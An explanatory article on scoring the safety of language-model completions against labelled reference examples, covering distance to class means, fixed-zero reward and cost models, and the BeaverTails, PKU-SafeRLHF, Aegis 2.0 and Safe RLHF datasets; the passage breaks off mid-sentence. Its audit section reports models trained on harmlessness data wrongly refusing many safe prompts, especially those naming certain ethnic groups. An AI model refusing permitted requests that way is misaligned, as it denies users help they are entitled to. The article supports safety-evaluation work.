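# Scoring the safety of AI completions against curated safe and unsafe reference examples

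## How a completion is scored against reference examples

A completion is the text a language model produces in response to a prompt. People can often tell whether a completion is safe by reading it, but no company can pay people to read everything its model writes. One alternative is to judge each new completion by comparing it with completions that people have already labelled safe or unsafe. Each of these labelled completions is called a reference example, or anchor, and all the examples that share a label form a reference set.

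"Human feedback anchoring" is a fair description of this design, which several systems share in part, but it is not the name of a single published algorithm. Similar phrases already have other meanings. *Be My Tutor* (2026) uses "feedback anchoring" for a prompting technique in which a model tutoring another model must first pick out one technical concept from the question, so that its criticism stays on the subject. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses "anchor" for a different mechanism, in the training of a model that grades answers.

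### Annotators, red teams and reward models

The people who label or compare completions are called annotators. Most who work on the popular models are professionals, often hired through data vendors, and they follow detailed written instructions. Developers usually use annotators' judgements for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, annotators rank several completions of the same prompt. Second, the developers combine the rankings wherever more than one person ranked the same completions. Third, they use the result to train a reward model, which gives any completion a number. Fourth, they adjust the language model so that its completions get higher numbers.

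Unsafe examples are harder to collect than safe ones because a well-behaved model seldom produces them unprompted. One way to get them is red teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output and record the results. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 22 practitioners who build or use red-teaming datasets, argues that the makers of such a dataset determine what counts as harm when they decide which harms to provoke and how to label them. If nobody on the team thought of a certain harm, the unsafe reference set will contain no example of it.

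### Why a comparison between two answers is not enough

Annotators find it easier to choose between two answers than to score one, so most preference data consist of pairwise comparisons, which record that one answer to a prompt is better (or safer) than another. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early red-teaming exercise that used such comparisons, in which 324 people tried to make chat models misbehave and at every turn picked the more harmful of two replies.

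A record of which answer is safer doesn't show whether either answer is safe. Suppose a user asks how to make a nerve agent. Answer A gives the full method, and answer B gives the method with one step missing. An annotator will correctly mark B as safer, even though neither answer should ever reach the user.

A reward model trained on comparisons inherits this gap, and the mathematics shows exactly where. The standard version, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two completions, the probability that a judge prefers B to A is

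P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))).

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 1 for B and 0 for A give a probability of 73%, and so do scores of −8 and −9. Adding the same constant to every score does not change how well the model fits the training data, so the zero on the scale has no meaning. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore says that developers should test such a model on fresh comparisons and on its downstream effects, and should not read its raw score as an absolute measure.

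This matters most when a system has to choose among bad options. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N completions and the system returns the one with the highest reward. If all N are unacceptable, the user still gets the least bad one. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) found that the selected answer failed a minimum standard more than twice as often when N was 32 as when it was 1. Their standard was general quality rather than safety, but the gap in the data is the same.

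Labelled examples provide the fixed reference point that scoring otherwise lacks. A developer can measure a new completion's distance from the examples, use them to calibrate a learned scale, or show them to the judge.

### Measuring distance to a safe and an unsafe set

Measuring the distance between texts requires turning them into numbers. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar texts get embeddings that are close together. Some embeddings come from small models built for the purpose, and others come from the internal activations of a language model. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

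Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, gives the scoring rule in a simple form. First, embed every reference example and scale each embedding to length one. Next, average the safe ones and average the unsafe ones, and scale each average to length one too. These averages are the class means (also called centroids or prototypes). Then embed the new completion and compute

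score = cosine to the safe mean − cosine to the unsafe mean.

The cosine measures how closely two vectors (lists of numbers) point in the same direction. For vectors of length one, it is the sum of the products of matching entries. In an invented example, the safe mean is (0.8, 0.6) and the unsafe mean is (0.6, 0.8). A completion at (0.96, 0.28) has a cosine of 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.936 to the safe mean and 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.800 to the unsafe mean.

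| Completion | Cosine to safe mean | Cosine to unsafe mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.936 | 0.800 | +0.136 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.800 | 0.936 | −0.136 |

A positive score puts a completion nearer the safe examples, a negative one nearer the unsafe. Subtracting one mean from the other gives the same answer here: the difference of means is (0.2, −0.2), and multiplying it into the first completion again yields 0.136. (With real data the raw averages have different lengths, and the two methods can then rank completions a little differently.)

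The subtraction is necessary because similarity to safe examples alone would get this case backwards. The unsafe mean has a cosine of 0.96 to the safe mean, higher than the 0.936 of the completion that just scored as safe. Kadadekar found that similarity to safe examples alone is a poor guide on real data too. The numbers here are invented, but the two means would also be close with real embeddings, which pick up topic strongly. An explanation of how to pick a lock and a refusal to explain it are both about locks.

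*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a method that uses the closest match instead of an average. The method, Bi-Anchor, which He and colleagues introduced in 2024, rates the risk of examples meant for training. In the paper's version, it compares a new example with each of ten harmful anchors and takes the highest cosine as the risk score. This can catch a rare kind of harm that an average would hide, as long as one of the ten resembles it. But one badly chosen anchor can determine the score.

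The score still has to be turned into a decision about whether a completion is safe, and ROC-AUC is one measure of how well it separates safe completions from unsafe ones. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random safe completion scores higher than a random unsafe one. Suppose two safe completions score +0.136 and +0.02, while two unsafe ones score +0.05 and −0.136. The safe completion scores higher in three of the four possible safe-unsafe pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

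The other metric is the false-safe rate, the share of unsafe completions that the method accepts as safe. If the method accepts every completion that scores above zero, it accepts one of the two unsafe completions, a rate of 50%. Raising the threshold to +0.1 lowers the rate to 0% but also rejects one of the two safe completions. ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a method with a good ROC-AUC can still make a filter that nobody would want to use.

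### Fixing a point on a learned scale

The alternative is to leave distances alone and repair the reward model's missing zero. Rho and Lee do this by changing the question that annotators answer. Alongside the candidate completions, the annotator gets one more option, which is to reject them all. The model treats rejection as a competitor with a score of exactly zero, so the probability of choosing completion y becomes

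P(y) = e^R(y) / (1 + the sum of e^R over all the candidates).

The 1 in the denominator is the reject option, since e⁰ = 1. With two candidates scoring 1 and 0, annotators should choose the better one about 58% of the time, the other 21%, and reject both in the remaining 21%. If both scores were five points lower, annotators should reject both nearly every time. Adding a constant to every score made no difference in the Bradley–Terry model, but here it changes how often annotators should reject both, so training can determine the constant from the data. Annotators would, on average, sooner accept than reject a completion that scores above zero.

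This design uses the labelled examples only to train the reward model, which then scores new completions without referring to them. Rho and Lee report 70% fewer false acceptances than ordinary best-of-N sampling when they tuned the system for caution. However, a score of zero doesn't represent the same standard for every prompt. They assume that annotators' tolerance varies with the prompt, being stricter for a factual question than for a poem, and the model learns each score relative to that varying standard. For the score to measure safety, annotators would also have to use the reject option only for unsafe answers, because rejecting two dull but harmless answers moves the zero just as much as rejecting two dangerous ones.

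### Showing the examples to a judge

The most direct way to use reference examples is to show them to the judge, which for a language model means putting them in its prompt. *CFSafety* (2024) does this in a set of safety tests. Its prompt for each category of question contains a definition of the safety issue, some ethical guidelines and several scored examples that set the standard for the scores. A judge prompt in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) also has a slot for examples. They are necessary because the prompt's written rule is crude and counts a response as safe only if it refuses on ethical or legal grounds. That rule works when every question is designed to draw out an unsafe answer, but it would mark an ordinary answer to a harmless question, such as a request for a soup recipe, as unsafe.

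In *RRC* (2026), a judge model compares the new completion with each of a small, fixed set of anchor responses to the same prompt, and the reward is proportional to the number of anchors the completion beats. The paper's theoretical analysis favours fixed anchors over ones drawn from the current outputs of the model in training, because with those the standard would change whenever the model did. The method ranks completions by general quality. If it were used to score safety, the meaning of a score would depend on how safe the anchors were, because a completion can be safer than every anchor and still be dangerous.

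Human judges can use reference examples too. Developers often check annotators against "gold-standard" labels, which the developers have assigned themselves. Coyne points out that this check depends on an assumption about whose judgement counts. It measures whether the annotator agrees with the developers, which is the right test only if the annotator's job is to stand in for them.

### Drift and disagreement

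All of these methods assume that the reference examples keep their meaning. Reference drift is any change that makes old reference points misleading. New kinds of harm may appear, the policy behind the labels may change, or users may start asking for things that the examples never covered. A change to the embedding model can also cause drift, even if the examples stay the same. In the worked example, suppose an updated embedding model swaps the two coordinates. The same completion then moves from (0.96, 0.28) to (0.28, 0.96), and its score against the stored means changes from +0.136 to −0.136.

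In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of failure. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings of 10,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, then disturbed the embeddings without retraining the classifier. At a disturbance they describe as about 2%, ROC-AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator watching confidence would have noticed little.

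The disturbance may be much larger than the one degree stated in the abstract. One form of it, as defined in the paper, adds an independent random error to every coordinate. An error of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates moves an embedding of length one by about 0.6 in total, or roughly 30 degrees. According to the paper, real model updates may also shift embeddings differently. It still makes sense to retrain, or at least retest, an embedding-based classifier on fresh labelled examples whenever the embedding model changes. For a method based on class means, this includes embedding the whole reference set again.

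Annotator disagreement is a different problem because it can exist from the start. Two careful people can read the same completion, and one will call it safe and the other unsafe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are judgements made under instructions and time pressure, within a particular culture, and are not ground truth like the answer to a sum. A developer who needs a single label typically takes the majority view, so a completion that three out of five people called safe is treated the same in the safe set as one that all five called safe.

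According to Coyne, whether a majority label loses anything depends on the annotators' purpose. If they are applying the developers' own policy, a dissenting vote is mostly noise and a majority label is fine. If they are showing what a community finds acceptable, the three-to-two split is the finding, and the developer should keep it as a proportion. Outsiders can seldom tell how large the problem is in a given dataset. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of the major RLHF papers, which found that most of their methods sections don't report how often annotators agreed.

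## BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis 2.0: where reference examples come from

Kadadekar took his reference examples from three public datasets: BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, which researchers at Peking University built, and Aegis 2.0, from the chip company NVIDIA. All three contain prompts, language models' answers to them, and labels for whether the answers are safe. BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0 also reuse prompts from older data that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released in 2022. Problems with that older data explain several of the later teams' choices.

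### Anthropic's earlier data

Anthropic published 38,961 red-team attacks on its own models with the paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). People attacked models of three sizes and four types, from a plain language model to one trained with RLHF. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, but the other types showed no such trend. The harmful outputs ranged from offensive language to subtler advice that was unethical but not violent.

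Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset came out the same year. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and describe how Anthropic collected it. For the helpful part, paid crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of two. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm because it wanted varied data.

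The harmless part therefore consists of pairwise comparisons, and the audit shows that these can badly mislead anyone who reads them as safety labels. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 conversations that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5% the model failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. A developer who used the preferred answers as a safe reference set would get nearly four harmful examples for every acceptable one, and about as many failed responses as harmful ones.

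These percentages are rough because the auditors did the labelling themselves and only one of them read each conversation. Their standard may also be too strict in places. Some crowdworkers asked harmless questions, such as what the user would write with alphabet soup, and it would be wrong to refuse those. Others asked about violent crimes. The dataset has no severity labels, so both kinds of conversation count equally.

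The audit also tested what models learn from the data. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models without extensive safety training, so that any caution would come from the dataset. After training on the full data, GPT-2 large refused 61% of unsafe prompts in a standard test, but also 34% of safe ones. A copy trained only on the helpful part refused about 0.1% of each.

The unnecessary refusals were more common for some groups of people than for others. The auditors inserted each of 50 identity terms into 50 test prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The likely cause is that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the data, among the red-team prompts, while "old"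 and "young" appear more often in the helpful part.

To test this explanation, the auditors removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of the identity terms and trained the models again. GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell to 23%, but its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, to 49%, so part of the change may be a general drop in refusals. For one of the other two models, refusals of safe prompts rose slightly. The imbalance probably explains only some of the unevenness. The audit did not test scoring by distance, but the same problem could arise there. If a group's name appears mostly in unsafe examples, mentioning the group can move a harmless completion towards the unsafe mean.

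### Three datasets that label each answer

All three later datasets label answers as safe or unsafe, instead of only recording which of two answers is safer. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the oldest. An overlapping team made *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), and *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents NVIDIA's dataset.

| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
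|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Anthropic's red-team data and a second set of safety prompts | Mostly written by models | Four existing collections, one of them Anthropic's |
| Answers | Alpaca-7B | Three Alpaca models | Mistral-7B, with refusals by Gemma-2-27B |
| Labellers | Over 70 people | 28 people, with AI assistance | 12 people and a jury of three models |
| Size | 30,207 question-answer pairs, later about 100,000 | 265,000 pairs | 34,248 samples, about half with an answer |
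| Harm categories | 14 | 19 | 12 core and 9 finer ones |
| Degrees of harm | None | Minor, moderate, severe | None, but a "Needs Caution" label |
| Reported agreement | 81.68% on safe or unsafe (larger version) | No figure in the main text | About 74% |

#### BeaverTails

For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues took the first question from each red-team conversation and had Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, answer it several times. They set the randomness high so that the answers would differ. The first release has 7,774 distinct prompts, and about three quarters of them have exactly three answers.

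Annotators judged the question and answer together, so a pair with a harmful question could still be labelled safe if the answer removed the risk, which the team calls risk neutralisation. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks which household items would make a bomb. The reply warns that this is illegal and suggests a non-explosive alternative with balloons. The pair counts as safe, although a filter that checked only the question would have blocked it.

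This rule was hard to apply at first. According to the first version of Ji and colleagues' paper, annotators spent the first two weeks judging whether a pair was safe and ranking the answers in a single step. Annotators and researchers disagreed so often, especially over what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like, that much of the ranking data was unusable. The team then split the work into two stages. Annotators first checked each pair against the 14 harm categories, including hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse, and marked it safe only if it passed every one. They then ranked the answers. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%.

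The annotators' instructions also show how much a "safe" label depends on the dataset's own rules. One example answers a question about January 6th with a false account of a Ukrainian election, and the instructions count it as safe because the error has no bearing on safety, law or morality. They count as unsafe an answer that wrongly reassures someone about eating 4,000 mg of salt, and also a strong political opinion, such as calling most Trump supporters poorly educated. A developer who uses these examples also adopts these rules and the judgement of a team whose members, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, came from similar cultural backgrounds.

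The larger release contains 333,963 labels but only 99,734 distinct pairs, so each pair has about three labels. The agreement figure of 81.68% comes from this release. In the smaller release, which Kadadekar used, a single annotator labelled each pair, so nobody can tell which labels a second annotator would have disputed.

#### PKU-SafeRLHF

PKU-SafeRLHF relied much more on models to write prompts. A large Alpaca model wrote 64% of them, and a version of WizardLM with its restrictions removed wrote another 14%. PKU-SafeRLHF gave these models guidelines and examples for each of the 19 harm categories and asked for three prompts of increasing severity. This gives more even coverage than waiting for red-teamers to think of each harm, but the prompts can cover only harms on the list.

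The severity levels depend on who suffers and what it would take to recover. Minor harm is a short-term setback that a person can recover from without help. Moderate harm usually breaks a law, may seriously hurt an individual or affect a group to a limited extent, and needs professional or government help. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and responding to it takes national or international resources. A developer can use these labels to keep an insult and an attack on public health in separate reference sets.

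The team also tried to avoid the garbled answers that the high randomness setting had produced in BeaverTails. For each prompt they generated one answer at the normal setting and ten at a higher one, then kept good answers that differed from each other and filtered out garbled text. Ji and colleagues report 32% less garbled or unclear content than in BeaverTails. Garbled text is a particular problem for a safe reference set because it is rarely harmful, so annotators may well label it safe.

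#### Aegis 2.0

For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues gathered prompts from Anthropic's data and three other collections, including one of jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety rules. Mistral-7B complied with so many of the harmful requests that the dataset had too few refusals. The team therefore had Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 answers that decline or redirect.

At least three people labelled each sample, but they labelled the whole conversation. If a user asks for bomb instructions and the model politely declines, the conversation can count as unsafe because of the question, even though the answer is what a developer wants. Ghosh and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. If the majority of annotators called the conversation safe, the answer inherited the safe label. If the majority called it unsafe, three language models voted on the answer alone. These jury labels made a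 large difference: a classifier trained without them scored 0.51 instead of 0.75 on one test of judging answers. (The score is F1, which combines missed harms and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

Annotators could also describe a harm that was missing from the list. The team later sorted these descriptions into nine finer categories, including malware, fraud and manipulation. Letting annotators do this partly fills the gap in red-teaming data that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described. It can reveal an unlisted harm, but only if some prompt has already provoked it.

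### From dataset to reference set

A developer has to select reference examples, not just sort every answer into safe and unsafe. Kadadekar reports how many examples remained after each step of his selection. The last column below is the total of his training, validation and test portions.

| Dataset | Records in the release | Usable answers | After removing duplicates and contradictions | Kept for the main comparison |
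|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 30,207 | 30,207 | 30,120 | 11,597 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 82,118 | 164,236 | 159,478 | 23,212 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 33,416 | 15,930 | 14,247 | 5,867 |

The PKU-SafeRLHF count doubles at the first step because each record holds two answers. Aegis loses 17,486 records at that step, more than half its total, because they lack an answer or a usable safe-or-unsafe label for it. Most of these are probably the standalone prompts, of which Ghosh and colleagues count 16,880. A prompt without an answer can't serve as an example of a safe or unsafe completion, though it may be useful for training a filter on users' requests.

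Kadadekar merged exact repeats of the same prompt and answer, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing in the prompts. Otherwise, an answer that appears five times would count five times in the class mean. It could also land in both the reference set and the test set, and the method would then score well by matching a text it had already seen. Where two copies had opposite labels, he dropped both, since the data doesn't show which label is right. This makes the remaining labels look more settled than they were. BeaverTails lost only 87 answers at this step, but contradictions were unlikely to appear with only one annotator per pair.

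Kadadekar kept only BeaverTails prompts with at least one safe and one unsafe answer, and only PKU-SafeRLHF records in which one answer was safe and the other unsafe. This rule removed the most data from the two Peking datasets. Without such matching, the safe and unsafe sets can differ in topic as well as safety. Anthropic's data would be an extreme case. The auditors found "oregano" and "squash" among the typical words of the helpful part, and slurs and words about crime in the harmless part, so a difference of means between those parts would largely separate cooking from crime. To check for this problem, Kadadekar scored the prompts without the answers. These scores separated safe from unsafe examples well above chance on the full datasets, and at or near chance on the matched ones.

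Matching discards every prompt that drew only unsafe answers. If Alpaca nearly always answered one kind of request unsafely, the matched set will contain few examples of that kind of harm, even though a filter may be most needed there.

The developer also has to keep all answers to a prompt together when dividing the data. Otherwise a method could do well on the test by recognising a question from training. Kadadekar assigned about 70% of prompts, with all their answers, to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing.

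Aegis could not support the same matching because only six of its training prompts had both safe and unsafe answers. Kadadekar instead kept only the answers that the jury had labelled. Ghosh and colleagues took an answer's label directly from the human vote only if that vote was "safe", so every answer labelled this way is safe. If the two sources had been mixed, a method could have scored well by telling apart the kinds of conversation that people and the jury had labelled. The remaining answers all come from conversations that people had called unsafe, and most are themselves unsafe (683 of the 948 in the test portion).

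Whether people or models should supply the labels is a separate decision. Models are cheap and apply a rule consistently, but different models can make the same mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues chose their jury partly because its labels correlated with those of WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, so agreement between the jury and WildGuard is weak evidence that either is right. A test set labelled by the same jury would not expose mistakes the jury also made in the reference set. People and AI can also label jointly, as they did for PKU-SafeRLHF, although Kadadekar classes those labels as human.

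**Coverage of harm types.** An average can hide rare harms, so categories with few examples need special care. Ji and colleagues say that child abuse and animal abuse are under-represented in BeaverTails, and Ghosh and colleagues report the same of threats and sexual content involving minors in Aegis. A developer can draw an equal number of examples from each category or keep a separate mean for each. Because categories overlap, equal numbers can still give some harms extra weight. In PKU-SafeRLHF, economic crime and white-collar crime often occur together (correlation 0.55), so sampling both equally overweights financial wrongdoing. Kadadekar did not check his results by category.

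Leaving borderline cases out of the reference sets gives cleaner class means, but the sets then contain nothing from the region where a filter's decisions are hardest. The datasets' annotations can help identify these cases. BeaverTails annotators rated their confidence from 0 to 3, and Aegis annotators could choose "Needs Caution", which Ghosh and colleagues let each developer treat as a reason to block or to allow. One sensible option is to exclude borderline cases from the means and use them to test the threshold.

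A developer who combines datasets to fill gaps in coverage should relabel the examples under a single policy, because the same label can mean different things in each dataset. Otherwise, the same kind of answer may end up in both the safe and unsafe reference sets. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked existing safety labels against written policies and found that labels flipped for several reasons. One is that some datasets label the prompt alone, while others label the prompt and answer together. A refusal to help with a crime is safe under the BeaverTails rules, for example, but many moderation datasets would label the criminal request itself unsafe. Harm categories also did not match, and borderline examples flipped easily.

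The reference answers should resemble the completions they will judge. Those in the first BeaverTails release average 61 words and come from one small 2023 model. Ghosh and colleagues list their reliance on Mistral-7B as a limitation. A newer model may give harmful advice in longer, better prose, and an embedding may register the style as well as the harm. Fresh examples from the model under test would reduce the mismatch, but collecting the unsafe ones would take another round of red teaming.

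## Safe RLHF: a learned safety scale with a fixed zero

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses two learned scales. A reward model scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model gives more harmful answers higher scores. The researchers, at Peking University, repeatedly collected fresh examples from the model they were training.

Safe RLHF asked annotators to judge helpfulness and safety separately because the two often conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organised answer is more helpful but less safe than a refusal. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, against 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. They still disagreed on about a third of the safety comparisons.

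### How safety labels fix the zero

A cost model trained only on comparisons would lack a meaningful zero, just as an ordinary reward model does. It could give two answers costs of 3 and 1, or of −1 and −3, and fit the comparisons equally well, because the gap is 2 either way. But if costs above zero mean unsafe and costs below zero mean safe, both answers are unsafe under the first pair of costs and safe under the second.

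Dai and colleagues settle this with labels. Annotators recorded which answer in each pair was more harmful, and also whether each answer was safe under the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails. Call the more harmful answer w and the other one l. Let s be +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and let σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the curve from the Bradley–Terry model. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the average over all pairs of

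−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w × C(w)) − log σ(s_l × C(l)).

The first term is the ordinary comparison. The other two penalise any answer whose cost is on the wrong side of zero. (In the later rounds the team also added a small penalty for very large costs.) If annotators labelled both answers in the example unsafe, the loss strongly favours the first version:

| Costs | Comparison term | Two label terms | Total loss |
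|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| −1 and −3 | 0.13 | 4.36 | 4.49 |

If they had labelled both answers safe, the totals would be the other way round.

The label terms can also be read as comparisons with an imagined answer exactly on the boundary, where the cost is zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a real answer with cost C is more harmful than the imagined one is σ(C − 0) = σ(C), which is 95% for a cost of 3 and 5% for a cost of −3. An "unsafe" label therefore counts as a judgement that the real answer is more harmful than the imagined one, and a "safe" label as the opposite. Nobody has to write the imagined answer, because only its cost enters the formula.

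Rho and Lee's reject option works in much the same way, except that its standard varies with the prompt, while Dai and colleagues' annotators applied the same 14 categories to every prompt.

### Training under a cost limit

Ideally, training would make answers as helpful as possible while keeping every answer's cost at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. They set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

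A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful answers. If nine answers have a cost of −4 and the tenth, a harmful one, has a cost of +6, the average is −3, which satisfies even the stricter limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the model will meet the limit on average.

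To enforce the limit, training maximises the average reward minus λ times the average cost, and adjusts the weight λ as it goes:

new ln λ = old ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit).

In the third round, α was 0.04 and λ started at 1. An average cost of −1 would be 2 above the limit of −3, so ln λ would rise by 0.08 and λ would go from 1 to about 1.08. Harm would then count for slightly more in the next step. Whenever the average is below the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more.

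Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Very high and very low fixed weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one.

The adjustment to λ depends on where zero is on the cost scale. Adding 5 to every cost would change an average of −4 to +1, and λ would start rising even though the model was no more harmful.

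Even with the zero fixed, a developer still has to choose a limit on the average cost. In its experiments, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) set the limit at −4 for a Llama model, whose average cost was already low, and at 0.8 for a Qwen model, which needed a more permissive limit. A limit of 0.8 allows an average on the unsafe side of zero, so two models can both meet their limits and still differ greatly in safety.

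### The 2023 experiment

The team started from Alpaca-7B and trained three successive models, Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3. In each round, the current model wrote three to six answers to each prompt, and annotators labelled and ranked them. The team trained new reward and cost models on these judgements, then used those models to train the next Beaver. Before the second and third rounds, the team also attacked the latest Beaver and added the prompts that had exposed new weaknesses.

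On the team's test prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges also rated Beaver-v3 well above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness, so it had not become safer just by refusing everything.

These results are for a small model from 2023, tested on single questions rather than conversations. The test also included a tenth of the red-team prompts, but the researchers had written those to attack Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2. The failure rate against new attacks designed for Beaver-v3 would probably have been higher than 2.45%.

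### Why each round needed new labels

A cost model learns from answers that an earlier model wrote. Training then rewards the new model for helpful answers with a low cost, so a harmful answer that the cost model wrongly scores as safe gets the same reward as a safe one. The new model therefore produces more of these answers, and the cost model makes mistakes more often. Checking it against the old labels won't reveal these mistakes because the old data contain few such answers.

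One of Beaver-v1's failures shows how this could happen. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, it said it could not answer, discussed concealed knives and semi-automatic guns, then repeated that it could not answer. A cost model that had learned to treat "I cannot answer" as a sign of safety would give this answer too low a cost. Once an annotator has labelled such an answer unsafe, the next cost model may learn to tell it from a real refusal. Other attacks got harmful answers by asking the model to play a role, or to write a program that judged government officials by race.

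Prompts also wear out, because one that the model answers safely every time no longer supplies unsafe examples.

The cost models' accuracy suggests that the boundary between safe and unsafe answers became harder to learn after the first round. The first cost model put 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero. The second and third managed 84.5% and 85.9%, even though the team had trained each one on new labels. Accuracy at ranking pairs stayed between 74% and 76%. One likely reason is that Alpaca's answers were easy to classify, while the later Beavers gave more half-refusals and faced prompts written to trick them.

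### Does the zero stay in place?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result for the Safe RLHF cost model. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the model gave a cost above zero to all 534 unsafe answers, but also to 422 of the 466 safe ones. A filter with a threshold of zero would therefore have had a false-safe rate of 0% but blocked 91% of the safe answers.

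This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 accuracy figures. The gap is too large to be chance, so the two teams may have used different versions of the model or the data. Pandit and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels.

The counts come from a single threshold, so they don't show what went wrong. If safe answers still tend to have lower costs than unsafe ones, the zero has shifted and a developer can fix the filter by raising the threshold. If they don't, the cost model needs retraining. ROC-AUC would help tell these cases apart.

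Pandit and colleagues blame the comparisons, which they say can outweigh the labels. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. When a safe answer is repeatedly compared with a safer one, the comparisons push its cost up. In their worked example, the safer answer's cost is fixed at −0.9, and the other safe answer's cost ends up at about +0.1, on the unsafe side of zero.

But that example doesn't match the 2023 loss, in which every comparison includes a label term for each of its two answers, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. With one label term per comparison, the second answer in the example settles at −0.45, which is on the safe side. In real training the safer answer's cost can also fall, which widens the gap without pushing the other answer above zero.

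Their other explanation, that the cost model reacts to alarming words, is more plausible. In one example, a user asks how a character in a book could pick a lock. The answer says this is unrealistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith, yet the model gave it a cost of 0.80. Such examples show that the problem exists, but not how much of the 91% it explains.

Pandit and colleagues' classifier did much better on the same 1,000 examples, wrongly flagging 22 safe answers and missing 8 unsafe ones. They also trained language models with each cost model, keeping the rest of the Safe RLHF method unchanged. Human evaluators judged 64.0% of answers safe after training with the original cost model and 75.3% after training with the classifier. The test prompts and the classifier's training examples both came from the team's own collection, so this comparison probably favours the classifier.

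Dai and colleagues had found the opposite in 2023. When they used a safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with the combined loss. They explain that labels locate the boundary, and comparisons provide the direction for training. The two teams used different classifiers, and GPT-4 judged one experiment while people judged the other, so it remains unclear whether the comparisons help. Either way, a developer should test the zero on freshly labelled answers from the current model before using it as a threshold.

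### SafeDPO: safety labels without a cost model

A developer can also use the labels without learning a cost scale. A team at LG AI Research released one such method, SafeDPO, in 2025, and *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. SafeDPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO trains the model to favour the preferred answer in each pair more strongly than its starting version did.

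SafeDPO begins with pairs that annotators have ranked by helpfulness, and uses the safety labels to edit them:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Kept |
| Safe | Unsafe | Kept |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swapped, so that the safe answer is preferred |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discarded |

When a pair has one safe and one unsafe answer, SafeDPO can also demand a wider gap between them. DPO gives each answer a score: a constant times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The loss for a mixed pair is

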